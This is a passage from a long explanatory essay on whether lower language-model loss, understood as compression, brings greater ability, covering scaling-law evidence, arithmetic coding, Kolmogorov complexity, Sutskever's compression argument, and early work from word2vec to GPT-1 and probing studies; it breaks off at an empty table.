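Mowshowitz points out that the loss in this series hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then dropped sharply during 2026. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from post-training and reasoning, except for GPT-4.5, which was a larger model. The plateau could be evidence against premise 2, but it could equally mean that OpenAI stopped greatly increasing its pretraining compute. The chart can't be used to tell which, because it plots loss against date. Raschka wrote that he would still love to see it with training compute on the horizontal axis.

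OpenAI attributes the 2026 drop mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to AI systems helping with the work. Research can lower the loss without extra compute. Microsoft claims that pretraining MAI-Base-2 was 4 to 12 times more compute-efficient than pretraining DeepSeek's V4 Pro Base, according to TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft MAI Base 2*. If even the lower figure is right, two developers using the same amount of compute could end up with quite different losses.

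Part of the plateau may also be an artifact of OpenAI's change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart does not correct for this. Suppose the newer tokenizer splits the same code into 10% fewer tokens. A model that predicts the code exactly as well as GPT-4 did would score 1.01 instead of 0.91, so the chart would hide some real progress. This effect would not explain the drop in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

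Researchers can avoid the problem by dividing the total loss by the number of bytes in the text. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, has suggested this for comparisons between companies. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, by Taylor and McCoy, proposes another way to adjust for the tokenizer.

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the whole shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but possible, since OpenAI admits that the test set is small. With little text, an unusual set of files can shift the average. Microsoft's score is somewhat reassuring, because MAI-Base-2 uses OpenAI's tokenizer and scored close to the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, by Suleyman's account. But one outside score, measured by Microsoft itself, cannot confirm the shape of a curve over four years.

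Nobody knows the floor for this code either, and the significance of a given drop in loss depends on it. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove 44% of the remaining avoidable loss if the floor were 0.60, but only 15% if it were 0.30. Pachocki expects that as models approach the floor, their loss will fall more slowly and each small gain will add more to their abilities. OpenAI cannot test this without knowing the floor.

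### Does lower loss bring more ability?

Kaplan, Hoffmann and their colleagues deliberately varied compute and measured the resulting loss, so the claim that more compute lowers loss has better evidence than the two claims that build on it. The first of these is that models with lower loss are more capable, and the second is that the lower loss causes their greater capability.

OpenAI's models support the link between loss and ability only loosely, since they also improved greatly from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 while the loss barely changed. Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 175 billion weights, provide better evidence. Across 74 multiple-choice tasks, their scores at learning from examples in the prompt tracked their perplexity, regardless of size. A small model and a partly trained large one with the same perplexity did about equally well, which suggests that loss helps predict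 ability beyond what size alone can predict.

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that the model with the lowest perplexity is not always the most accurate, because perplexity also depends on confidence. For example, on ten yes-or-no questions, a model that always puts 95% on its preferred answer and is right eight times has an average loss of 0.64. A model that always puts 70% on its preferred answer and is right seven times has a lower loss, 0.61, even though it makes more mistakes.

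It is harder to show that lower loss causes better results, because successive models differ in much besides their loss. Mowshowitz accepts Pachocki's account that groundbreaking results began once OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of 0.76, but asks how much of the correlation exists because everything improves over time. A developer could test this by training base models that differ only in pretraining compute and giving them identical post-training. OpenAI's essay doesn't include such a comparison.

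Even that experiment would not quite show that lower loss causes ability, because a developer cannot change the loss directly. Training changes the weights, and the new weights may improve both the predictions and the answers to questions. The causal claim makes most sense as a claim about what networks have to learn to predict better. Lowering the loss by memorising the test code would not make a model better at mathematics.

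### Why nobody can match abilities to losses in advance

Scaling laws support predictions of a model's loss but not of its abilities. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote of OpenAI's chart that nobody on Earth had predicted which ability would appear at which loss. The speaker in Microsoft AI's keynote transcript *Microsoft Build 2026* (June 2026) makes the broader claim that exponential growth in computation "leads to predictable advances in AI capabilities".

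You can't tell from a forecast of a model's loss which abilities it will gain, partly because the loss is an average over every token, and most tokens have nothing to do with any particular ability. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on following a proof. If training raises the probability of the correct token in those places from 0.1 to 0.9, the model has become far better at proofs, but its average loss falls by only 0.002. Learning a common formatting habit that raises the probability of one token in ten from 0.5 to 0.55 lowers the loss by 0.0095, over four times as much.

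Abilities can also appear abruptly while predictions improve smoothly. If a proof takes 50 steps and a model gets each step right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it completes about one proof in 200. At 99% per step, it completes about 60% of them. Someone testing only for finished proofs would see almost none and then a sudden rise, and could not have predicted the loss at which this would happen without knowing how each step's accuracy depends on loss.

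Finally, a base model may have an ability before anyone finds out how to use it. According to OpenAI, GPT-4 could already make productive use of chain-of-thought reasoning, but the company's reasoning models came later, after targeted training to bring the ability out. When people notice an ability therefore depends on post-training and on which tests they run. Pachocki extrapolates from recent progress to predict transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. He writes that he does not know what they will be and that OpenAI may not yet be testing for them.

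## Why prediction and compression are the same problem

Premise 3 is that lower loss means a shorter compressed version of the text, and that a shorter version means the network has found more regularities. Anyone can check the first claim by hand, but the second is less certain.

### Storing a story in six bits

A lossless compressor replaces a file with a shorter one from which a program can rebuild the original exactly. It gives short codes to likely content and long codes to unlikely content. There are 2ⁿ codes of n bits, so a code of that length can identify an item with probability 1/2ⁿ. An item of probability p therefore needs about −log₂ p bits, which is also the loss, in bits, for predicting it with probability p.

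The ideal code length for a token is usually not a whole number of bits. A token with a probability of 0.9 should take only 0.15 bits, but if each token has its own code, no code can be shorter than one bit. Arithmetic coding, which dates from the 1970s, avoids this limit by storing the whole message as a single number between 0 and 1. According to *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression* (2026), it also works particularly well with probabilities that change with context, as a language model's do.

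In the story about the ship, the next three tokens were "left", "the" and "harbour", and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among all the tokens in the vocabulary, in a fixed order, giving each a share equal to its probability. It keeps the share of the token that came next and divides that share again, using the model's new probabilities.

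| Token | Share kept | Remaining interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | First half | 0 to 0.5 | 1/2 |
| the | Third quarter | 0.25 to 0.375 | 1/8 |
| harbour | Third eighth | 0.28125 to 0.296875 | 1/64 |

The position of each share is arbitrary here because it depends on the order of the vocabulary, but the widths are not arbitrary. The encoder needs a binary fraction that identifies the last interval. It can use 0.010010 (18/64, or 0.28125), and it saves the six digits 010010.

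The decoder runs the same model. It finds that 0.28125 is in the first half of the interval, so the first token was "left". It then computes the model's probabilities after "left", finds which part of the remaining interval contains the number, and repeats this for each later token. Here the last interval lines up exactly with six binary digits. In other cases arithmetic coding wastes a bit or two in total, not per token. If the model had given "harbour" a probability of 0.25, the last interval would have been twice as wide and five digits would have been enough.

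Any predictor is a compressor, and the length of its compressed file is its total loss. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss et al., 2023) points out that developers who minimise this loss are already training for maximum compression. This is why OpenAI can describe its base models as compressors.

A compressor can also be used to get probabilities, by compressing the text so far and then compressing it again with each candidate token added. If "harbour" makes the compressed file 3 bits longer, its probability is 2⁻³, or 1/8. If "airport" adds 7 bits, its probability is 1/128. These probabilities may need rescaling to add up to 1. Delétang and colleagues did this with gzip, a common file compressor, and used it to fill in the right half of photographs from the left half. The results were much noisier than those of DeepMind's language model Chinchilla, though neither produced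 a coherent picture. One reason for gzip's noisier results is that it saves space by replacing long repeated strings, and this saving often doesn't show when the data grows by a single byte.

*Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) finds the same imbalance more widely, with compressors built from language models competing with the best compressors, while predictors built from ordinary compressors do poorly. Its main result is that good language models are equivalent to good compressors of a restricted kind, called monotone. Predictors and compressors can each be converted into the other, but not every compressor makes a useful predictor.

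People can also act as the predictor. In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, asked people to guess each character of a passage until they got it right, and recorded how many guesses each one took. An identical twin of the guesser, who would make the same guesses in the same order, could rebuild the passage from those numbers alone, so the numbers are a compressed form of the passage. Most of them are 1, so they take few bits to store. Shannon used such counts to estimate the entropy of English, the average number of bits per character that the best possible predictor would need. He estimated it to be between 0.6 and 1.3, compared with the 8 bits per character that a plain text file uses. Nobody has measured this minimum for OpenAI's code.

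### The shortest possible description

An ideal compressor would replace a file with the shortest program that outputs it, so the file would shrink to its Kolmogorov complexity. The file's regularity can then be defined exactly as how much shorter this program is than the file. The first million digits of pi have very low complexity because a few lines of code can generate them.

Jorma Rissanen proposed minimum description length in 1978 as a rule for choosing between models. It selects the model that minimises the bits needed to describe the model plus the bits needed to describe the data using it. This guards against memorisation, because a network that stored its whole corpus in its weights would have almost no loss on that corpus, but describing the weights would take as many bits as they saved. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) describes the rule as learning by compression without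 overfitting.

Solomonoff induction, from 1964, is the matching ideal for prediction. It averages the predictions of every possible program, with a starting weight for each of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so one extra bit halves the weight. On any text, its total loss in bits exceeds that of any given program by at most that program's length. If the best practical predictor of web text were a billion-bit program, Solomonoff induction's total loss would be at most a billion bits higher, or about 0.00007 bits per token over 15 trillion tokens. It needs no prior knowledge of language, but no computer can carry it out, because it would have to run every program, including those that never finish.

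These ideas led some researchers to treat compression as a goal for AI. In 2006, Marcus Hutter, one of Delétang's co-authors, set up a prize for compressing a file of Wikipedia text. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) describes an attempt to approximate the ideal compressor with a neural network. It cites the prize as its original inspiration and the equivalence of compression and intelligence as its premise.

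### What two datasets have in common

In a 2023 talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, transcribed in *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"*, Sutskever used the same ideas to explain why predicting raw text should help with other tasks. He began by noting that when a network learns from labelled examples, mathematical guarantees link its training error to its error on new ones. Learning without labels has no such guarantee. The developer trains the network on one objective and hopes it will do well on another.

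Sutskever proposed a thought experiment with two datasets. X could be a large body of raw text, and Y a set of English sentences with French translations. A good enough compressor, given both in one file, will use patterns in X to shorten Y. Suppose X compresses to 1,000,000 bits on its own and Y to 50,000, but the two together compress to 1,020,000. The 30,000 bits saved measure the structure X and Y share. After compressing X, the compressor needs only 20,000 more bits for Y. Fewer bits mean better predictions, so a predictor that has learned from X predicts Y better.

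For the ideal compressor, a theorem about Kolmogorov complexity makes this exact apart from a small correction:

K(X and Y together) = K(X) + K(Y, given X)

The last term is the length of the shortest program that can output Y given access to X. Compressing X and Y in one file therefore works about as well for Y as any method designed specifically to use X. In Sutskever's terms, the ideal compressor has no regret, because no other method could have gained appreciably more from the unlabelled data.

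To apply this to real systems, Sutskever compared a neural network to a small computer whose program is its weights. In this view, gradient descent searches for a program that compresses the data, and larger networks come closer to the ideal compressor. Joint compression also suits ordinary training, because the loss on two datasets is the sum of the losses on each. He offered this as a useful way of thinking and said the match is only approximate.

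The argument explains how unlabelled data can help, but it doesn't show that any particular dataset will. Sutskever acknowledged that the data might be random numbers, which have nothing in common with any task. He also granted that the behaviour of GPT models can be explained more simply by their learning what usually follows what on the internet, where a document that has repeated a pattern will probably repeat it again. For more direct support, he turned to an OpenAI experiment with images. *Does compression research have any analogue of training behavior in ML research?*, a forum post about the talk, recounts an exchange about where the comparison between training and compression fails. The order of the data affects what a neural network learns but makes no difference to Kolmogorov complexity.

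### Language models against ordinary compressors

Delétang and colleagues tested how well language models compress in practice by combining them with arithmetic coding. They compressed a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, small greyscale patches of photographs, and recorded speech. The language models had to compress the data in separate 2,048-byte pieces, while the ordinary compressors in the table below could work on the whole file. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original, without counting the size of the model.

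| Compressor | Wikipedia text | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| LZMA2, a stronger general compressor | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 |
| PNG, designed for images | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
| FLAC, designed for audio | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 |
| Transformer with 3.2 million weights, trained on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 8.9 | 53.4 | 23.1 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion weights | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |

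(The paper's abstract gives lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech, which would not change the ranking.)

Chinchilla's result in the text column is probably inflated, since its training data included Wikipedia. The image and speech columns are better evidence. Chinchilla learned almost entirely from text, but it compressed images better than PNG and speech better than FLAC. The small transformer, trained only on Wikipedia, made both kinds of file more than twice as long. The ability to compress unfamiliar data therefore came with scale and varied training, not from the transformer architecture itself. The large models picked up patterns within each 2,048-byte piece as they read it, without changing their weights.

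None of this shows that better compressors are better at other tasks. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared 31 publicly available base models on 12 benchmarks covering general knowledge, programming and mathematics. It also measured how many bits per character each model needed to compress web pages, code and mathematics papers. These texts all dated from mid to late 2023, to reduce the chance that a model had trained on them. Measuring bits per character made it possible to compare models with different tokenizers, and every model had the same amount of context.

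Average score and bits per character had a correlation of −0.93, where −1 would mean a perfect straight line. A model's score typically differed by about 3 percentage points from the score its compression predicted. The models came from different companies and had different tokenizers and training data, so the pattern is not limited to one model family. But Huang and colleagues found a much weaker relationship when the text did not match the skill, for example when they compared scores on general knowledge with compression of code. They also left out the Qwen models for mathematics, because these appeared to have trained on the test questions and scored higher than their compression predicted.

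Researchers disagree about the shape of the relationship. In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) used a large new set of GitHub code and found that the relationship was logarithmic rather than linear. On a logarithmic curve, a cut from 0.3 to 0.2 bits per character would raise the score by almost twice as much as a cut from 0.5 to 0.4. This would fit Pachocki's expectation that small gains become more valuable as the loss falls. A correlation among finished models cannot show that compression caused the higher scores. The gap between matched and mismatched text also suggests that predicting each kind of text takes different skills.

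### Do the weights count?

Minimum description length includes the size of the model as well as the compressed data. The table above leaves out the model, even though nobody can decompress the file without the weights. At two bytes per weight, Llama 2 takes up 14 gigabytes. Adding that to the compressed Wikipedia file gives 1,409% of the original size, and for Chinchilla the figure is over 14,000%. gzip takes up a few kilobytes at most.

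Even with its weights included, the small transformer compresses the gigabyte of Wikipedia to 17.7% of its original size, ahead of LZMA2 at 23.0%. Delétang and colleagues found that the best model size grows with the amount of data. Beyond that size, extra weights take up more space than they save by compressing the data further.

A developer's own training corpus is much larger than a gigabyte. Llama 3.1 405B takes up 6.5 trillion bits at two bytes per weight, but it was trained on over 15 trillion tokens, so the weights add only about 0.43 bits per token. The weights add 0.8 bits per token for Chinchilla, which was trained on 20 tokens per weight, and 9.3 bits for GPT-3, which was trained on 1.7. Following DeepMind's advice to train a network of a given size on more text therefore also reduces the number of bits the weights add per token.

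Prequential coding avoids sending the weights. The sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first batch of text using the network's poor predictions, then both train their copies on that batch before going on to the next. The receiver needs only the compressed text and the training program, and the total length is the sum of the losses on each batch, measured before training on it. Delétang and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier that this compresses better than sending the weights when a network has many more weights than it needs, but they did not use it because both sides would have to carry out the whole training.

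Pretraining on a corpus that the network reads once works in much the same way, since the network predicts each batch before learning from it. The size of the weights is therefore not a serious objection to treating pretraining as compression of the corpus. It does make Chinchilla a poor way to store a gigabyte of speech, so its low figure on speech is better understood as a test of prediction on unfamiliar data.

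### Bits spent on noise and style

Much of the information in a text may not be worth learning, and some of it is noise that no model can predict, such as the digits of a stranger's phone number. This noise adds the same amount to every model's loss, so it does not affect comparisons between models. If one model has a lower loss than another on the same text, and the difference is not due to chance, it must have captured some regularity that the other did not.

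But the regularity that makes data compressible may be trivial. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026), a philosophy paper, accepts that understanding and compression often go together, as they did when Kepler found his laws of planetary motion, but adds that "not every compression is like Kepler's". gzip can shrink a table of planetary positions by encoding repeated digits more compactly, which reveals nothing about orbits.

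In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen gives rough figures for how many bits per character a model needs to encode text as it learns more regularities. Random guessing needs 8 bits. Knowing letter frequencies reduces this to about 5, and knowing words and spelling to 3 or 4. At about 2 bits, a model's sentences start to make sense. After that, each improvement is tiny. For example, a model that cannot decide between "he" and "she" in "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream" uses one extra bit, or 0.014 bits per character over the sentence. Branwen concludes that the last bits are the most valuable because they require the most intelligence. He considers human performance, about 0.7 bits per character, the level at which nobody could deny that a model understands what it reads.

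Experiments with people cast doubt on that yardstick. In *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, Buck, Fabien and Lawrence asked 60 people, including staff of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, to guess the next token in random web documents, and showed them the correct token after each guess. The players were right on 29% of 18,530 guesses, while GPT-3 was right 49% of the time on the same dataset. A model with only 125 million weights beat all but one of the players. Practice seemed to help little, as the seven people who made over 500 guesses scored between 26% and 32%.

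Buck and colleagues also wanted to compare losses, but nobody can write down probabilities for fifty thousand tokens, so they showed players two possible next tokens and asked how likely each was to be the real one. By this measure, the players did worse than a two-layer toy model. This second result is weaker, because the method assumes that everyone would give the same probabilities and penalises people who are bad at expressing confidence as a number. Shannon's estimate, which converts to a perplexity of about 7 to 60 per token, was also much better than the players' results. However, he used only two guessers and a single biography of Thomas Jefferson, and his guessers may have been more skilled.

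These players could understand a web page better than a 125-million-weight model could, yet the model was better at predicting the next token. Buck and colleagues explain that much of the task is guessing sentence structure and word choice, which is of little use for most purposes. They still think next-token prediction is the best pretraining task, because its data are so cheap. Huang and colleagues' results also suggest that learning style does not keep models from learning more useful things, since the models that compressed best also did best on benchmarks.

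### Short programs that training may not find

Sutskever's argument describes an ideal compressor that nobody can build. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that a low loss does not show that a network approximates this compressor. A network can lower its loss by learning which tokens tend to occur together, while Solomonoff induction weighs every program that could have produced the text.

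Data that a short program can generate may still be hard to predict. A short program produces all the digits of pi, but a predictor that does not carry out the calculation has to treat each new digit as random and needs about 3.3 bits to encode it. In ordinary text, the answer to a long multiplication follows from a short procedure, but a network that has not learned the procedure can predict most of the digits little better than chance. Gradient descent is not guaranteed to find the procedure, and a transformer does a fixed amount of computation per token, so it cannot run some short programs.

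This objection weakens Sutskever's explanation more than it weakens premise 3. A network can find a shorter program than it had before without finding the shortest one, and every reduction in loss on new text is a reduction in code length. The paper also grants that a network may learn rich internal structure and carry out algorithms. Goldblum and colleagues' finding that language models assign higher probability to sequences with simple formulas suggests that training tends to move networks toward shorter programs. But premise 3 does not guarantee that a network will find any particular regularity, including the ones people care about most.

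### How far away the limit is

Even if a perfect predictor of text would have to be intelligent, this may be useless in practice, which is why Branwen suspected a magic trick. One of his examples was AIXI, a theoretical agent that solves artificial intelligence on paper but can't run on any computer because it relies on Solomonoff induction.

A pseudonymous blogger, nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, divided the case for scaling into four steps:

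1. More compute and data will keep lowering the loss.
2. The loss could fall all the way to the entropy of text.
3. A model that had learned every pattern in text would have a large fraction of all human abilities.
4. The loss falls fast enough for models to become noticeably more intelligent at an affordable cost.

He accepted the first three and doubted the fourth. The abilities people want might depend on a final reduction in loss so small that ordinary test sets would not be large enough to detect it.

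Under the formula fitted to DeepMind's runs, an ability that appears once half of the remaining avoidable loss is gone would need about 50 times the compute, while one that appears only in the last 1% would need about a hundred billion times. Compression theory alone gives no way to tell which abilities are in which group.

GPT-3's success had persuaded Branwen, but nost thought this evidence was weaker than it looked. On most tasks in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-3 with examples in its prompt did about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that had been further trained on each task. Nost predicted that larger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not, though he wrote when he published the draft that he no longer fully endorsed everything in it.

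That prediction has failed, since OpenAI's models have resolved open problems in mathematics. Post-training and long reasoning contributed to those results, and the loss measures neither, so the results do not show how much of the gain came from compression alone. nost's logical point still holds for abilities that no model has yet shown, because the only evidence that models could gain them with a feasible amount of compute is extrapolation from the abilities they already have.

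## What early text predictors learned, 2013 to 2019

Compression theory does not predict which regularities a network will find, so researchers trained text predictors and looked inside them. Much of this work dates from 2013 to 2019 and used models over a thousand times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B. Some of its conclusions have held up, but others depended on how the researchers set up their tests.

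### Words as vectors

In 2013 Google researchers released word2vec, a program that learns a vector for every word in a vocabulary. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, described two versions. One predicts a word from the words on both sides of it. The other, called skip-gram, predicts the surrounding words from the word in the middle. In "The ship left the harbour", with a window of two words on each side, "left" has to predict "the", "ship", "the" and "harbour". Over a text of T words, skip-gram maximises

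(1/T) × Σ log p(neighbour | middle word)

where the sum runs over every middle word and all its neighbours. Each word has one vector for its role as middle word and another for its role as neighbour. The probability depends on their dot product, which is the sum of the products of their matching numbers.

Calculating a softmax over hundreds of thousands of words at every step would be slow. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) replaced it with negative sampling. For each real neighbouring word, the program draws k random words and learns to tell the real pair from the random ones.

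The best-known result of this period is that the word vectors for "king" − "man" + "woman" give a vector close to "queen". Suppose each vector had only two numbers, roughly standing for royal and female, with man = (0.1, 0.1), woman = (0.1, 0.9), king = (0.9, 0.2) and queen = (0.9, 0.9). The result is (0.9, 1.0), and the nearest word is "queen". Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, and nobody assigns meanings to them.

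On a test of 19,544 such analogies, the best skip-gram vectors, trained on 6 billion words, scored 65.6%. Accuracy rose most when the vectors and the training text both grew. In a smaller test of the other version, vectors of 50 numbers trained on 24 million words scored 13.4%. Making the vectors 12 times longer or the text 33 times longer raised the score to about 24%, and doing both raised it to 50.4%.

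word2vec is not next-token prediction, because it uses words on both sides and ignores their order. Its predictions are also only a means of getting the vectors. When the task was to choose the missing word in a sentence from five options, skip-gram scored 48.0%, while recurrent networks trained as language models scored 55.4%. But the king and queen result came from next-word prediction in the first place. *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (2013) found it in the input weights of a neural language model.

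### Where the vectors get their structure

Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014), worked out what skip-gram with negative sampling learns. Suppose a corpus yields a million pairs of nearby words, of which 1,000 have "Canada" in the middle and 2,000 have "snow" as the neighbour. If the words were unrelated, they would occur together about twice. Suppose they actually do so 20 times. With k = 5, the program also sees about 5 × 2 = 10 random pairs of "Canada" and "snow". Its best estimate of the probability that such a pair is real is therefore 20/30, which corresponds to a dot product of ln(20/10), or 0.69. In general, the best dot product is

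log [P(word, neighbour) / (P(word) × P(neighbour))] − log k

The first term is pointwise mutual information, which linguists had long calculated from counts to measure how strongly two words go together. Skip-gram therefore approximates a table of these values with two much smaller sets of vectors. Levy and Goldberg's vocabulary of 189,533 words gives a table of 36 billion cells, though many of the word pairs never occur. Two sets of 500-number vectors contain 190 million numbers. The match is exact only if the vectors are long enough, and shorter ones lose accuracy, mostly on rare pairs.

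This account has held up, and *Correspondence Analysis and PMI-Based Word Embeddings* (2024) still relies on it. *Analogies Explained* (2019) used the same statistics to derive the king and queen analogy, with error terms for how real text departs from the ideal case. The vectors therefore capture regularities, as premise 3 requires, but these are simple enough that a program could also find them by counting.

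### The missing input words

The analogy scores were less impressive than they looked because the program skipped the three words in the question when it searched for the word nearest to the result. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, allowed all words and found that the nearest one was the third word of the question in 93% of cases. For the question "man is to woman as king is to what?", the nearest word is usually "king". Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, found that accuracy on Google's published vectors fell from 74% to 21% when input words were allowed.

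This is because the step from "man" to "woman" is often too short. If it added only 0.2 to the second number in the example above, "king" would move from (0.9, 0.2) to (0.9, 0.4), which is still closer to "king" than to "queen". Since the program has to skip "king", it can choose "queen" just because that is the next nearest word. Linzen tried ignoring the analogy and returning the nearest neighbour of the third word, which got 70% of plurals right. Across all categories this scored only 24%, against 60% for the full method, so the offsets do carry some information.

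Excluding the input words also distorted research on bias. "Man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker" became a famous example of sexism in word vectors, but the program could not have returned "computer programmer" as its answer. When Nissim and colleagues removed that restriction, it returned "computer programmer". They stress that other methods do find human biases in these vectors. By then, researchers had largely stopped using analogies to test newer, context-dependent models, although *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2025) still includes them, alongside measures that check for nearness to the input words.

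### Predicting one character at a time

Karpathy (2015), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained networks to predict the next token in text, using single characters as tokens. He used LSTMs, recurrent networks that learn when to keep, change or erase the contents of their memory cells. Predicting even the letters of "hello" requires memory, because the first "l" should lead to another "l" and the second to "o".

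A network with about 10 million weights, trained on 474 megabytes of Linux source code, wrote code with proper indentation and matching brackets. But it also used variables it had never defined and returned values from functions that should return none. Karpathy sampled text from another network as it trained on *War and Peace*. The network first learned to put spaces between groups of letters, then learned short common words, then longer words, and much later, topics spanning several words. Branwen described the same order, from surface patterns to content, five years later.

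Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, found single cells that were active only inside quotation marks, or that counted down the length of a line. The network could learn directly only from links between characters up to 100 apart, yet the quotation cell worked over about 230 characters, so the network had learned a rule that extended beyond its direct training. On *War and Peace*, it also reached a lower loss than an n-gram model that used the previous 20 characters (1.08 against 1.20 per character). The network's file was at most 11 megabytes, compared with 3 gigabytes for the n-gram model.

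Karpathy found interpretable behaviour in only about 5% of cells, and he identified it by looking at coloured text. Later researchers confirmed that training a network on prediction can produce internal features nobody specified, but a cell that matches a human concept may be only one part of how the network represents that concept.

### From predictor to classifier

Researchers then tested whether this learning could help with other tasks. In *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning* (2015), Dai and Le trained an LSTM to predict the next word, then used its weights as the starting point for a text classifier. They also pretrained the network to read a passage and reproduce it. Both kinds of pretraining made classifiers more stable and better at new examples. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2016) reported that next-word pretraining was very effective on every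 dataset tested.

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI trained an LSTM with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon product reviews, or 38 billion bytes. The model learned to predict the next byte, without labels for whether a review was positive. They trained a linear classifier on its internal activations, which scored 91.8% on a standard test of film-review sentiment, above the previous best of 90.2%.

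Most of the classifier's information came from one unit. A threshold on that unit alone classified 92.3% of IMDb film reviews correctly, compared with 92.9% for all 4,096 units together. When the researchers fixed the unit at a high or low value during text generation, the network wrote positive or negative reviews, respectively. This is stronger evidence than a classifier's score because it shows that the unit affects the network's predictions.

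The training data made this result more likely. The researchers chose to train on reviews because reviews resembled the test, and knowing whether a customer is happy helps greatly in predicting the rest of a review. Jonathan Donnelly and Adam Roegiest reported in 2019 that removing the sentiment unit hardly affected a classifier, and that 100 randomly chosen units could do better than the sentiment unit alone. The network had therefore learned sentiment without labels but had not stored it in just one place.

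Three systems made pretraining a general method in 2018. Matthew Peters and colleagues built ELMo, which combines an LSTM that predicts the next word with one that predicts the previous word. Unlike word2vec, it gives a word a different vector in each context, so "bank" has one vector in a sentence about rivers and another in a sentence about finance. Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder's ULMFiT continued next-word training on text from the target field before training the classifier. Radford and colleagues at OpenAI built GPT-1, a decoder-only transformer with 117 million weights.

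| System | Pretraining text | Use on a new task | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | About 30 million sentences, mostly news | Its vectors feed an existing specialist model | Better on all six tasks, e.g. question answering from 81.1 to 85.8 |
| ULMFiT | 103 million words of Wikipedia | Further training of the whole network | 18–24% fewer errors on most of six classification datasets |
| GPT-1 | About 7,000 unpublished books | Further training of the whole network with a small output layer | Best published score on 9 of 12 datasets |

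In the clearest comparison, from the GPT-1 paper, the same network averaged 74.7 across tasks with pretraining and 59.9 without it. The base model also got steadily better at several tasks as pretraining went on, without being trained on them. This is early support for premise 5. In 2019 OpenAI took the idea further with GPT-2, which attempted tasks with no training beyond pretraining.

The best established conclusion of the period is that pretraining on raw text makes a network much easier to adapt, and every current language model relies on this. But better scores after further training don't show what the network learned from prediction, so other researchers tested for particular kinds of knowledge.

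### Grammar

In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb has to agree with "keys", although "cabinet" is closer. A model that relies on nearby words will predict "is". In 2016, Tal Linzen, Emmanuel Dupoux and Yoav Goldberg tested LSTMs on such sentences. A network trained specifically to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural had an overall error rate below 1%, but one trained only to predict the next word made many more errors, especially when a misleading noun came between subject and verb. The researchers concluded that language modelling alone was not enough to learn this kind of grammar.

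About two years later, Kristina Gulordava and colleagues (2018) overturned that conclusion with larger, more carefully tuned LSTMs trained on English, Italian, Hebrew and Russian. They also replaced words in their test sentences to make grammatical nonsense, so that a network could not rely on which words usually occur together. In Italian, the network chose the right word form in 92% of the original sentences and 86% of the nonsense ones, compared with 95% and 88% for Italian speakers. The earlier failure therefore came largely from the particular network, not from next-word prediction.

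### Probes and their controls

A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property from a model's activations, whereas agreement tests use only the model's predictions. The sentiment classifier was one example of a probe. Most of the best-known probing work from 2019 used BERT, a Google transformer that learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. Like word2vec, BERT is not a next-token predictor, so results about it support the argument only indirectly.

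John Hewitt and Christopher Manning (2019) tested whether BERT and ELMo represent the structure of sentences. A parse tree links each word to the one it depends on. In "The ship that left the harbour sank", "harbour" is next to "sank", but in the tree "sank" is one step from its subject, "ship", and three from "harbour". They looked for a single linear transformation of a model's word vectors that would make the squared distance between any two words match the number of steps between them in the tree. They then built a tree for each sentence by linking the words whose transformed vectors were closest together.

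A probe trained to find sentence structure in the models' word representations recovered 82.5% of the correct links between words from BERT and 77.0% from ELMo. Linking each word to its neighbour recovered 48.9%, and the probe recovered 59.8% from a version of ELMo with random LSTM weights. Training had therefore added a good deal of information about sentence structure, though the probe had learned from sentences with hand-marked trees.

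Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks to check how much of a result is due to the probe. A control task gives every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label. For example, "ship" might always be 17 and "harbour" always 4. The language model cannot have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them well must be memorising them. They compared a control task with a real task, labelling parts of speech such as noun and verb, on ELMo's first layer.

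| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
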